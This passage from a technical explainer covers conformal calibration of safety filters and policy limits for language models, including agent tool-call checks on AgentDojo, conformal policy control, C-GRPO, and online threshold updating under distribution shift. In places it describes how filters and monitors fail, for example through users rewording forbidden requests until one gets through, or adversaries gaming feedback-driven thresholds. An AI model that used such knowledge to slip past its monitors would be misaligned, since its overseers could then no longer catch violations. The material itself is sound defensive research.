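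Each group's guarantee is marginal and assumes that the group's new fields are exchangeable with its labelled ones. The guarantee applies to individual fields rather than whole calls, so if a call has three fields with a 1% limit each, up to 3% of such calls could contain a released violation.

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of six models on AgentDojo, a set of tasks involving banking, office work, Slack and travel. Depending on the model, the calibration set had between 145 and 531 target fields, enough for a 1% limit. Credentials were much rarer, with at most 22 fields in any split and sometimes none. With credentials alone, the lowest limit the method could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6% across models, so it pooled credentials with targets and commands.

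Pooling made a 1% limit possible for the pool but not for credentials alone. If 15 of 500 pooled fields are credentials, a 1% limit on the pool guarantees only that at most 33% of credential fields are released violations. Rahman and colleagues observed no released violations among credentials, which they call "empirically controlled rather than individually certified". A separate high-probability guarantee at 1% would require about 300 credential fields, and there were only about 91 across all six models.

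Over 20 random splits with a 1% limit on target fields, separate thresholds kept the average violation rate between 0.0% and 0.3%, depending on the model. The comparison included four ways of choosing a single threshold, some of which gave extra weight to risky or rare roles. These either exceeded the limit, by as much as 20 percentage points, or reduced task success to 0.4% on one model.

The separate thresholds also reduced task success. When the system rejected every call with a flagged field, only 9% to 15% of tasks succeeded. In another comparison, average task success was 25% when the system restored trusted values and 35% with no filter. Violation rates were far below the limit, which suggests that the thresholds were stricter than necessary, and a better score might recover some of the lost tasks. The comparison of thresholds also used a diagnostic score that could access the text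 defining the violations, which a real system couldn't do. With a score that a real system could compute and a 2% limit, violation rates stayed at or below 0.3%, while the system blocked or changed 8% to 26% of harmless fields.

The method depends on assigning roles correctly. When Rahman and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the roles, the violation rate for targets was 1.9%, and with 30% mislabelled it was 4.5%. The number of fields from each run of the model also matters, because several targets from one run may not be independent. Rahman and colleagues count every field in their main results, but they suggest keeping one random field of each role per run, or giving the whole run a loss of 1 if any field of that role is a released violation.

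A limit on average risk for each group doesn't ensure that all the groups meet their limits at once. For that, Rahman and colleagues use the exact binomial test and divide δ equally among the groups. They also tried dividing it according to the data, which didn't help. With five groups and δ = 0.1, each group gets 0.02, which raises its minimum for a 10% limit from 22 clean labels to 38. Five languages would therefore need at least 190 labelled outputs, and more if any of the released ones were violations.

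## Can calibration set limits on the model that generates the outputs?

A team that limits the generator itself instead of filtering its outputs must also choose a number for that limit. Researchers have calibrated two such numbers: the share of probability from which a language model may draw its next word, and how far a retrained model may move from a safe one.

### Calibrating the choice of the next word

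A language model gives every possible next word a probability. **Nucleus sampling**, also called top-p sampling, ranks the words from most to least probable, keeps the shortest list whose total probability passes p, and draws the next word from that list. A common setting is p = 0.9, which excludes the many unlikely words that can turn a text into gibberish.

If the model's probabilities were accurate, about 90% of the time the list would contain the word a human writer used. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) checked this in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* and used conformal prediction to correct p. They scored each word in a human text by adding up the probabilities of all the words the model rated at least as likely. Suppose the model gives "the" 0.5, "a" 0.3 and "his" 0.15, and the writer chose "his". The score is 0.95, so a list that stops once its total reaches 0.9 includes "his",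 but one that stops at 0.75 doesn't. The calibrated p is the score at the usual conformal rank.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran OPT models, released in 2022, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, which gave 245,923 word positions. Models of every size were overconfident, the larger ones slightly more so. The overconfidence was worst where a model seemed most certain, so the researchers sorted the positions into ten equal groups by how spread out the probabilities were and calibrated p for each group. This made little difference to the generated text. On one measure of similarity to human writing, the calibrated version scored 0.933 and the ordinary one 0.920. On another, the scores were 0.840 and 0.843.

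Neighbouring words in a sentence depend on each other, so they aren't exchangeable. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the calibration with one random word from each sentence, which largely avoids the problem, and got similar results. The guarantee then covers one random word in a new text of the same kind.

The guarantee for each word doesn't extend to the whole text. If each list had an independent 90% chance of containing the writer's word, all the lists for a 20-word sentence would contain the right words only 12% of the time. Guaranteeing 90% for a 200-word text by adding up the chances of a miss would require a miss rate of 0.05% per word, and therefore at least 1,999 calibration words. The calibration also uses human text as the context for each word, whereas a model generating text soon has to continue its own.

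More importantly, a list that contains the writer's word can also contain harmful words. Correcting for overconfidence raises p, which adds both harmful and harmless words to the list. Whether a reply is a violation usually depends on how its words combine, and a false claim may consist entirely of likely words. A limit on violations therefore has to be calibrated on whole outputs.

### A safe model and an optimised one

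**Conformal policy control**, the method that Prinster and colleagues propose, works with whole outputs. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. The user has a safe policy, π₀, whose risk is acceptable, and an optimised policy, π_t, which someone has trained to perform better but hasn't shown to be safe. The method builds a limited policy between the two:

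π^(β)(a) ∝ min(π_t(a), β × π₀(a)).

The formula caps the probability of each output a under the optimised model at β times its probability under the safe model. The symbol ∝ means that the capped values are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers and the third is a violation.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 80% | 19% | 1% |
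| Optimised model | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Ratio of optimised to safe | 0.25 | 1.58 | 50 |
| Limited model, β = 2 | 38.5% | 57.7% | 3.8% |
| Limited model, β = 10 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% |

With β = 2, the caps are 1.60, 0.38 and 0.02, so only the third answer's probability exceeds its cap. After capping, the three values are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.02. They total 0.52, and dividing each by 0.52 gives the percentages in the table. Because of this rescaling, the third answer ends up 3.8 times as likely as under the safe model, even though β is 2.

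With β = 0.25, the limited model is the same as the safe model, and with β at 50 or more, it is the same as the optimised one. With β = 2, it gives the second answer 57.7% of the time, more often than either original model, so it isn't always a compromise between them. If the second answer is the most useful, this limited model is both more useful and much safer than the optimised one.

### Calibrating β on the safe model's outputs

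We could work out these violation rates because we knew which answer was the violation. A real user has only labelled outputs from the safe model and can't just count the violations among them, because the limited model would produce the same outputs in different proportions. **Importance weights** correct for this by counting each labelled output in proportion to how much more often the limited model would produce it than the safe model. Here the weight is min(ratio, β). With β = 2, the weights are 0.25, 1.58 and 2, and the weighted violation rate is (0.01 × 2)/0.52, or 3.8% again.

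Estimating the optimised model's risk doesn't require labelling its outputs or deploying it, so trying more values of β takes no extra labels. But choosing the loosest β that looks safe would still favour values whose risk was underestimated by chance, so Prinster and colleagues add an invented worst case and search upwards from the safest β.

1. Label a set of outputs from the safe model that played no part in training the optimised one.
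2. Start with the smallest β, at which the limited model is the same as the safe one.
3. Weight the labelled outputs for this β. Add an invented violation with the largest weight that any output could have.
4. If violations, including the invented one, make up at most α of the total weight, try the next β. Otherwise stop and use the last β that passed.

The search over β goes upwards, as in generalised conformal risk control, because risk doesn't have to rise with β. If the optimised model has learned to avoid a mistake that the safe model sometimes makes, a higher β reduces the risk from that mistake.

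Suppose the limit is 10% and the safe model's 50 labelled outputs consist of 40 copies of the first answer and ten of the second. A model with a 1% violation rate produces no violations in 50 outputs 61% of the time, so this is a typical sample. Once β is above 1.58, the real outputs have a total weight of 40 × 0.25 + 10 × 1.58, or 25.8, and the invented violation has a weight of β. The check is therefore

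β / (25.8 + β) ≤ 0.1,

which holds up to β = 2.87. At that setting, the limited model's true violation rate is 5.4%. If one of the ten second answers had been a third answer instead, the search would have stopped at β = 1.11, with a true rate of 2.6%. With more and more labels, β would approach 5.56, where the true rate is exactly 10%.

At the smallest β, all the weights are equal and the check is the same as in ordinary conformal risk control. It therefore needs the same minimum number of labels, which is nine for a 10% limit. If even the smallest β fails the check, the system falls back on the safe model.

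The process can continue over several rounds. In each round, the limited model's outputs are labelled, part of the new data trains a better model, and the rest helps calibrate that model's β. The weights must then account for the calibration data coming from several models, each of which depended on earlier data.

### Sampling from the limited model

The system generates outputs with the right probabilities by **rejection sampling**, which means drawing a draft from one of the original models and keeping it with a certain probability. For drafts from the optimised model, that probability is min(1, β × π₀/π_t). With β = 2, the system keeps every draft of the first two answers but only 4% of drafts of the third. It keeps 52% of drafts overall, so it needs about 1.9 drafts per output.

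Drawing from the safe model instead would keep only 26% of drafts, so each accepted output would take about 3.8 drafts. In general, drafting from the optimised model is more efficient when β is above 1, and drafting from the safe model is when β is below 1.

The system rejects most drafts of the third answer only because the safe model rarely gives that answer, so it never has to recognise a violation. It would reject an excellent answer just as often if the safe model rarely gave it. The system applies the limit only at the time of use, so the same two models can serve users with different risk limits without retraining.

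### The theorem and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss of the limited model ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The stability term, ε, is the average relative change in the chosen β when one case in the calibration set is replaced by another. The theorem assumes that the safe model's true risk is at most α, that the search finds a passing β, that the weights are exact, and that every output possible under one model is possible under the others. Blending a small share of the safe model into the optimised one takes care of the last condition.

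The extra term can be large when labels are scarce. In the example, swapping one harmless output for a violation reduced β from 2.87 to 1.11. Most swaps would change β much less, but if the average relative change were 10%, the bound would be 10% + 0.9 × 10%, or 19%. For generalised conformal risk control, Prinster and colleagues show how to choose a stricter target that compensates for a term like this one, and state that a similar adjustment would work here.

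The proof also requires the limited model to change smoothly with β, which the clipping formula ensures. Raising β by 1% raises each capped probability and the total used for rescaling by at most 1%, so no output's final probability can rise or fall by more than about 1%. This is an advantage over generalised conformal risk control, whose theorem requires smooth losses, because whether losses are smooth depends on the task.

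### Active learning and sequence design

The first test of conformal policy control involved active learning, in which a model selects the examples to be labelled next. Prinster and colleagues used three datasets, on robot-arm movement, noise from aircraft wings and healthcare use. They invented a constraint that unusual records were likely to violate. The model learns most from records whose labels are hard for it to predict, and these tended to be the unusual ones, so a learner without limits kept violating the constraint. With the limit on violations set at 20%, conformal policy control kept them at that level on all three datasets while prediction errors fell. In some cases, the limited learner's final errors were smaller than the unlimited one's.

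The second test used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols. The task imitates the design of biological molecules. A sequence counts as a violation if it breaks the rules for a feasible molecule. The safe model was trained on the history of a simple evolutionary search, and further training in each round pushed it towards higher-scoring sequences. Without a limit, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept this share within the chosen limits. With limits above 60%, the search found slightly better sequences than with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer tests on infeasible ones.

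A limit of 60% makes sense here because an infeasible sequence wastes one test and harms nobody, but it would be absurd for a system that answers medical questions. The experiments support the claim that the method can keep violations near a target over repeated rounds of training, but they don't test it on long written answers. The medical question-answering experiment in the same paper calibrated a filter on claims, not a limit on the model.

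### How realistic are the assumptions?

The user needs a model whose risk is already acceptable. Prinster and colleagues point out that this can be an earlier deployment or any other reasonable baseline if the limit is loose enough. Someone still has to establish that risk, and for a 10% limit the exact binomial test requires at least 22 labelled outputs with no violations. A model that refuses nearly every request would qualify but would be a poor starting point. Because it rarely gives useful answers, the limited model could give them often only with a very high β, which would also allow more violations.

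The system must also be able to calculate how likely each model is to produce a given output. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens. Anyone who runs both models can calculate it easily, but someone who gets only text from an outside provider can't. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio of the two models' probabilities when it can't be calculated, but they note that estimation errors invalidate guarantees of this kind.

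Long outputs cause another problem, even when the ratios are exact. If the optimised model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the safe model does, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Ratios can therefore vary widely between answers, so a few labelled outputs may carry most of the weight.

The theorem's exact weights are impractical to compute after the first round, because they involve every ordering of the calibration data. With 50 labelled outputs and one new one, there are about 10⁶⁶ orderings. The experiments therefore treated all past models as a single mixture and estimated the largest possible weight from samples. The guarantee doesn't formally cover either shortcut.

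The second one can fail badly. In the example, suppose the system estimated the largest weight from only the 50 labelled outputs, none of which was the third answer. It would get 1.58 instead of β, every β would pass the check, and the system would use the optimised model with its 50% violation rate. Including some of the optimised model's outputs in the estimate prevents this, since half of them would be the third answer. The algorithm already draws such outputs when it lists the values of β to try, and they don't need labels.

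Finally, the prompts must keep coming from the same distribution, because the weights correct for a change in how the model answers but not for a change in what people ask.

### Compared with a hand-tuned penalty

Developers usually keep a retrained model close to a safe one with a **divergence penalty**. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty weight times the divergence. The divergence is typically the average logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the safe model's. A developer picks a weight, trains the model, inspects its outputs and tries again.

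The divergence is a poor guide to the violation rate. In the three-answer example, the limited model with β = 2 has a divergence of 0.41 from the safe model and a violation rate of 3.8%. A model that keeps the first two answers in the safe model's proportions but gives the third 19.4% of the time also has a divergence of 0.41, but five times as many violations.

Like a penalty weight, β has no fixed meaning, and β = 2 would give a different violation rate on another task. But the developer can set β using labelled outputs from the safe model, whereas checking a penalty weight normally requires new outputs from a newly trained model. Prinster and colleagues prove a more general version of their theorem for any control parameter that changes the model smoothly enough, so a penalty weight could in principle be calibrated too. The developer would need to know the probabilities of outputs at every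 weight considered, which could mean training a separate model for each.

Another experiment by Prinster and colleagues illustrates the tuning problem. They took an existing method that searches for the highest point of a mathematical function while trying to avoid forbidden regions, and ran it at three sampling temperatures, which control how random its choices are. On its own, the method had violation rates well above the 40% limit at all three temperatures. Adding conformal policy control brought the rates well below the limit, with similar or slightly better results. But temperature isn't a divergence penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how conformal policy control compares with a well-tuned penalty.

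A penalty also has the practical advantage of adding no computation after training, while rejection sampling generates and discards drafts for as long as the system runs. A developer can easily combine the two by training with a rough penalty and then using the result as the optimised model for rejection sampling, which will usually leave fewer drafts to reject.

### Calibration inside training

Conformal policy control calibrates a limit after each round of training. C-GRPO, Fayyazi and colleagues' method for setting how many answers to sample for each training problem, uses calibrated thresholds during training. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes a group of answers to each problem and training makes the above-average ones more likely. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so a fixed group size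 wastes computation on easy problems and may be too small for hard ones.

C-GRPO starts with two answers and can increase the group to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32. At each size, it ranks the distinct answers by how often they appear and builds a conformal prediction set, using nearly the same score as conformal nucleus sampling. It stops when the set contains a single answer. For example, suppose five of eight sampled answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 20. The answer 15 enters the set only if the threshold is at least 5/8, the share of samples with a more common answer. With a threshold of 0.6, the set contains only 12 and sampling stops, but with a threshold of 0.7, the set also contains 15 and sampling continues.

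For any one group size, the chance of stopping with a single wrong answer is at most the chosen error rate, but the system can stop at any of five sizes, so the bound for the whole procedure is five times as high. With the initial error rate of 12% used for school mathematics problems, that would be 60%. Dividing the error rate by five would bring the overall bound back down to the chosen rate, but the reported runs didn't do this because weaker models would then rarely stop early. A wrong stop is also much less serious than a released violation, since it affects a training problem and no user sees the answer.

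Across six benchmarks, C-GRPO used 49% to 70% fewer samples than fixed groups of 32 and reached about the same accuracy. On the school mathematics problems, it averaged 10.4 samples per problem and took 3.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 11.7 hours for groups of 32. But fixed groups of ten took 4.2 hours and reached 53.1% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for C-GRPO, a difference that Fayyazi and colleagues consider too close to the noise to count as a gain. Most of the time saved therefore came from using smaller groups, and calibration mainly helped by finding a suitable size without trying several.

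### When the model changes after calibration

The coverage theorem for C-GRPO applies to a fixed model, but training changes the model at every step. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore recalibrate every 50 steps by having the current model answer the same 200 problems again. Over 300 steps, this takes 38,400 extra answers, which is practical only because a program checks them. A team that needed 50 human labels for each of the six calibrations would have to collect 300.

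At the checkpoints, coverage was never more than 0.2 percentage points below its target. This suggests that recalibration works, but it provides little evidence about the steps in between, when the thresholds are out of date. Fayyazi and colleagues derive a bound on how far the thresholds can drift, which grows with the square root of the number of steps. The bound depends on quantities they don't measure, so it doesn't provide a usable number.

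With only one calibration, before training began, the average group size was 18.2 instead of 10.4. The old thresholds wasted computation because the model had become better at the problems. An outdated safety threshold could instead allow too many harmful answers, because training that makes a model more helpful can also make it more willing to give them.

Reusing the same calibration problems makes the later model slightly dependent on them, because the first thresholds affect which answers the model trains on. This dependence is probably weak, since it arises only through a handful of thresholds at each checkpoint, but removing it entirely would take fresh problems each time, or 1,200 in all.

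Without recalibration, a guarantee can still hold after the model changes, but only in a weaker form. Fayyazi and colleagues use a standard result on changes in the data, and the same result applies to changes in the model. The risk can rise by at most the **total variation distance** between the old and new distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the three-answer example, the distance between the safe model and the limited model with β = 2 is 41.5 percentage points. The safe model has a violation rate of 1%, so the bound for the limited model is 42.5%, although its true rate is only 3.8%.

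Importance weights give a much better estimate when both models' probabilities are available. With them, a team that retrains its generator could reuse the 50 labelled outputs from the running example, if the scorer and the prompts stay the same. But uneven weights make the labels less informative. Suppose the new model is five times as likely as the old one to write each of five outputs, and 5/9 as likely to write each of the other 45. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the 50 labels are then equivalent to 18 equally weighted ones. That is too few for the exact test to support a 10% limit with 90% confidence, even if none of the released outputs is a violation.

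## When can no threshold meet the target, and what if conditions change?

A threshold only decides which outputs to hold back. If the generator makes many errors, any filter that meets the target has to hold back many outputs, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum.

### The least that any method must withhold

Suppose a share μ of all outputs are violations, and violations may make up at most a share α of released outputs. Let p be the share of outputs released.

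1. Released violations make up at most αp of all outputs.
2. Withheld violations make up at most 1 − p of all outputs, even if the filter withholds nothing else.
3. Every violation is either released or withheld, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).
4. Rearranging this, the withheld share, 1 − p, is at least (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The proof doesn't depend on the score, the calibration method or the number of labels, so a better score, a better calibration method or more labels can't lower this minimum. Kotte recommends calculating it before any calibration. In the running example, μ is 20%, and a 10% limit gives a minimum of 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

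The other two targets also require the filter to withhold a minimum share of outputs. If released violations may make up at most 10% of all outputs, that minimum is μ − α. If the filter may miss at most 10% of violations, it must withhold at least 90% of them. The table compares these minimums with what the thresholds from earlier sections withhold.

| 10% limit on | Minimum withheld | Threshold | Withheld in the running example |
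|---|---|---|---|
| Violations as a share of released outputs | 11% | just under 0.62 | 24% |
| Released violations as a share of all outputs | 10% | just under 0.70 | 18% |
| Share of violations missed | 18% | just under 0.35 | 60% |

The threshold in the first row meets the limit only on the labelled set and failed the exact binomial test.

Fifty labels also leave μ uncertain. With ten violations among 50 outputs, the exact 95% confidence interval for μ is 10% to 34%, so the true minimum for the first target could be from 0% to 26%.

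### Why real filters withhold more

With λ just under 0.62, the filter withholds 12 of the 50 outputs, seven violations and five acceptable ones. If the score ranked every violation above every acceptable output, the filter could withhold just six outputs, all violations. Four of the 44 released outputs would then be violations, a rate of 9.1%. The real score puts three violations below 0.62, and the filter can't catch them without also withholding acceptable outputs that score higher than they do.

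The search causes part of the gap. A λ just under 0.70 would withhold only 18% and still meet the limit on the labelled set, but the scan starts from the safe end and stops at the violation scoring 0.62. With a perfect ranking, the error rate would never fall as λ rose, so the scan would not miss a higher λ that met the limit.

The **AUROC** is a common measure of how well a score ranks outputs. For a filter, it is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random acceptable output. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The running example's score has an AUROC of 0.87. If the score carried no information about violations, the filter could meet a 10% limit only by releasing nothing.

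Kotte measured error rates and ranking. The error rates below are averages over five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For extracted names and structured records, the error rate is an average loss that gives partial credit. The last column shows ranking quality as the AUROC of the best of up to six scores.

| Task | Error rate | Minimum withheld for a 10% limit | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
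| Names in news articles | 36% | 28% | 0.71 |
| Names in Wikipedia text | 54% | 49% | 0.72 |
| Names in social media posts | 48% | 42% | 0.65 |
| Trivia questions | 44% | 38% | 0.82 |
| Search-engine questions | 80% | 78% | 0.81 |
| Science and mathematics exams | 52% | 46% | 0.60 |
| Humanities exams | 33% | 26% | 0.67 |
| Structured records | 3% | 0% | 0.82 |

The search-engine questions have one of the best rankings in the table, but a filter must still withhold over three-quarters of the answers. On the science exams the minimum is lower, at 46%, but a real filter would have to withhold far more because the AUROC is only 0.60.

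A bigger model helps with some tasks more than others. Between the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the minimum fell from 28% to 8% for humanities exams, but only from 82% to 67% for search-engine questions. These models are old and small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of what today's best models would need.

Better scores can close the gap above the minimum. Xu and colleagues built one from the way a model's stored knowledge changes its internal representation of the text as it answers. On six datasets, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a standard score based on the probability of the text. But building it required access to the model's internals and many judged answers (80% of each dataset). When the text has a reference source, another option is a small model trained to check whether one passage supports another.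 Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that such models matched or beat confidence ratings from language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

If losses are graded and the highest possible loss, M, is below 1, the minimum share of outputs to withhold rises to (μ − α)/(M − α). Suppose that every violation in the running example has a severity of 0.5, the highest on the scale, and the limit on average loss is 5%. The average loss is 10%, so the minimum is 0.05/0.45, or 11%, whereas the formula with M = 1 would give under 6%. The minimum is higher because withholding a mild violation removes less of the total loss.

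If the minimum is unacceptably high, the user can improve the generator or relax the limit. In the running example, a 15% limit lowers the minimum to 6%, and a 20% limit removes it. Kotte suggests setting the limit to the cost of withholding an output divided by the cost of releasing a violation. If these were £1 and £10, the limit would be 10%. However, that ratio is strictly the break-even point for a single output. A filter that released only outputs with less than a 10% chance of being a violation would have an average violation rate below 10%.

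### How labelled outputs stop being representative

Even when a threshold can meet the target, the guarantee depends on exchangeability, which can break if people start asking about different topics. In the example where ten of the 50 labelled outputs were in Spanish, a λ just under 0.70 released four violations, all in Spanish. If Spanish grows from 20% to 50% of traffic, released violations rise from 8% to 20% of all outputs, even though neither the filter nor the generator has changed.

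Several experiments have found such failures. Chen and colleagues removed doubtful claims from biographies, mathematical solutions and answers to search queries. They report that the factuality guarantee failed when the distribution changed or distracting material was added. They had given the models reference texts containing the information needed to answer, so poor retrieval can't explain the result.

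Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset to limit errors to 10% of released outputs, then applied them to another. He tested transfers from news to social media or Wikipedia, and from trivia to search queries. With these fixed thresholds, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases, ranging from 19% to 100%. In the other two cases, the filter released almost nothing.

The shift was probably not the only cause. Error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so any valid filter would have had to withhold at least 33% to 82% of outputs, depending on the dataset. In Kotte's main results, none of the three statistical bounds certified any threshold for extracting names or answering questions at a 10% limit, so the transferred thresholds seem to have lacked a guarantee even on the data they came from. Kotte also tested gradual change, which is somewhat closer to ordinary use,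 by calibrating on the earlier part of a dataset and testing on the later part. Fixed thresholds exceeded their limits in 15 of 25 cases.

Changing how a model runs can also break a guarantee, even if the model and the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters under 12 combinations of sampling temperature and quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Each model returned a set of possible answers that was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time.

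In one experiment on MMLU-Pro, the deployed model ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Calibrating under the same setting gave 90.2% coverage. Calibrating under each of the other 11 settings gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst.

Changing the temperature after calibration can make a set miss the right answer. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1, and calibration at that temperature keeps answers with a probability of at least 25%. The set contains the first two. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 66%, 24% and 11%, so the second answer drops out even if it is correct.

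The size of the effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target, so a team can't apply a standard correction. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate separately under each setting and use the most cautious of the resulting thresholds, which is valid whichever of those settings is in use. For a filter, this takes little extra work if only the scorer changes, because the team can rescore the same 50 labelled outputs.

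Users can also learn to get past a filter. Suppose it misses 9% of violations and someone rewords a forbidden request ten times. If the attempts are independent, at least one gets through about 61% of the time. The successful wording then spreads, so the filter misses a growing share of violations. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) models this as a game between the system and an adversary who chooses each question after seeing earlier rounds. The system draws its threshold at random from a distribution it keeps updating with users' partial feedback.

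### Weighting by likelihood ratio

If only the mix of prompts has changed, the old labels may still be usable. The **likelihood ratio** of a prompt is how common it is in live traffic divided by how common it was in calibration. Weighting each labelled output by its prompt's ratio makes the calibration set resemble the new traffic, much as importance weights corrected for a change of generator.

Take the Spanish example again, with Spanish rising from 20% to 50% of traffic. Each Spanish output gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The 50 weights add up to 50. For a new Spanish output, the check in conformal risk control becomes

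(weight of released violations + 2.5) / (50 + 2.5) ≤ 0.1.

The released violations can weigh at most 2.75 in total, which allows one Spanish violation, so the threshold falls from just under 0.70 to just under 0.48. (A new output in another language adds 0.625 instead of 2.5, but λ is the same.) At the new threshold, one in ten Spanish outputs is a released violation. These violations make up 5% of all traffic instead of 20%.

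The method has four main limits.

- The user must know the ratio. Here it comes from counting languages in the traffic logs, which takes no labels, but for free-form prompts someone has to estimate it, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the estimate.
- Weighting can't help with a topic that is missing from the calibration set. If users start writing in Portuguese, no labelled output says anything about how the filter handles it.
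- It assumes that the same prompt leads to violations as often as before. A model update that made Spanish answers worse would leave the weights unchanged.
- Uneven weights waste labels. In this example, the 50 labels are worth about 32 equally weighted ones.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, weight calibration examples by how close they are to the new prompt. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they report more reliable coverage than with standard conformal prediction, particularly when the subjects differed greatly. Aldirawi and colleagues use importance weights to extend their results on non-monotone losses to changing data. Neither method lowers the minimum withholding rate, because that rate depends on how often the generator errs on the new prompts.

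### Bounds that loosen as conditions change

A different kind of weighting doesn't require the likelihood ratio. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023), the user chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each labelled output before seeing the data. The risk bound then includes a penalty for whatever shift remains. For losses between 0 and B, it is

expected loss ≤ α + B × (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

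Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes if labelled output i and the new output swap places. If the data are exchangeable, dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the outputs are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the two outputs' distributions.

Suppose a team labelled 25 outputs before a change and 25 after it, and the two distributions are 20 percentage points apart. With a 10% target and equal weights, the penalty can be as large as 25 × 0.4/51, or 19.6 points, so the bound is nearly 30%. Halving the weight of the older outputs reduces the maximum penalty to 13 points. Ignoring the older outputs removes the penalty but leaves only 25 labels, so the filter can release at most one labelled violation.

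Teams rarely know when a change happened or how large it was. For gradual drift, Farinhas and colleagues give the most recent labelled output a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on. A 10% target needs a total weight of at least 9. With ρ = 0.99, 50 labels have a total weight of about 39, which is enough. With ρ = 0.9, the total stays below 9 however many labels the team collects, so the filter would have to withhold everything.

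Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that the true distances are usually unknown too. The formula is most useful for explaining why recent labels deserve more weight, but it seldom gives a number a team could promise to a customer.

### Updating the threshold after release

**Adaptive conformal inference**, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the threshold after every output. For the filter in the running example, a version of the rule is

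new λ = old λ + γ × (α − loss),

where γ is a step size and the loss is 1 for a released violation and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a released violation lowers λ by 0.009, and any other outcome raises it by 0.001. The threshold therefore holds steady when one output in ten is a released violation.

Adding up the steps shows what the rule controls. After T outputs, λ has changed by γT × (α − average loss), so

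average loss = α + (starting λ − final λ) / (γT).

The final λ can't be much below zero, because λ falls only after a release. If λ starts at 0.70, the average loss is at most about 17% after 1,000 outputs and 10.7% after 10,000. These limits hold for any sequence of outputs, including one that hostile users choose.

But the violation rate can be high for a week even when the long-run average is good. If users found a wording that produced violations with a score of zero, the filter would release 78 of them in a row before λ dropped below zero. With γ = 0.1, it would release only eight, but then every ten outputs without a released violation would raise λ by 0.1, whether or not that was safe.

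The average also counts withheld outputs as harmless, so the violation rate among released outputs can be far higher than the average. And someone has to judge every released output, or at least a random sample. A team that made 20 updates a day from such a sample would take 50 days to reach 1,000 updates.

### A doubtful result for online updating

Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference on the 16 transfers between datasets and reports that it exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of them, at all seven step sizes tested. This result is questionable because the update rule, as printed in the main text, the pseudocode and the proof, lowers the threshold after a high loss. Kotte's scores are higher for more reliable outputs, and the system releases any output that scores at or above the threshold, so it would respond to errors by releasing more.

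The results look as if the rule was running backwards, with errors making it more permissive and a lack of errors making it stricter. Such a rule would get stuck at both extremes. In eight of the 16 transfers, the system withheld 10% of outputs or less although around half or more of those it released were wrong, and in two others it withheld nearly everything. A correct rule would become stricter in those eight transfers and start releasing again in the other two. Larger steps also led to less withholding on average, 26% compared with 59% for the smallest.

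Kotte promises to release the code, which should settle the question. Until then, the 14 failures are poor evidence against online updating. The same doubt applies to Kotte's more favourable finding that online updating cut failures under gradual change from 15 of 25 cases to one. Even a correctly signed rule couldn't have met the limit on these transfers without withholding at least 33% to 82% of the output, depending on the transfer.

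Kotte gives a more general argument against relying on feedback from released outputs alone. An adversary could make the first released output a violation, which would make the error rate among released outputs 100%. A system guaranteed to stay within its limit at every moment could therefore never release anything. Kotte proposes a monitor that also gets labels for withheld outputs. It tracks the error rate at every candidate threshold and releases outputs only at thresholds where the error rate so far is provably within the limit.

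The monitor stayed within the limit on the 16 transfers only because it released nothing. On easier data, it released 65% to 97% of outputs in three tests and stayed within its limits of 10% for structured records and 40% for names. Even with labels for withheld outputs, the adversary in Kotte's proof still succeeds, because the label for a released output always arrives after its release. A good record at a threshold bounds past risk there, but the next output can still be different.

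### Noticing a change

A team can watch for some changes without any labels. If 18% of 1,000 outputs score above λ at calibration time and the share rises to 30% a month later, the outputs, the scorer or both have changed. A steady share doesn't rule out a change, because a new kind of violation may score like the acceptable outputs.

Detecting a rise in the violation rate requires labelling a random sample of released outputs. Suppose at most 10% of released outputs may be violations, and a team checks 30 a week and raises an alarm if it finds seven or more violations. If the true rate is exactly 10%, a false alarm occurs in 2.6% of weeks, but the chance of at least one over a year is about 75%. If the true rate doubled to 20%, the alarm would sound in only 39% of weeks.

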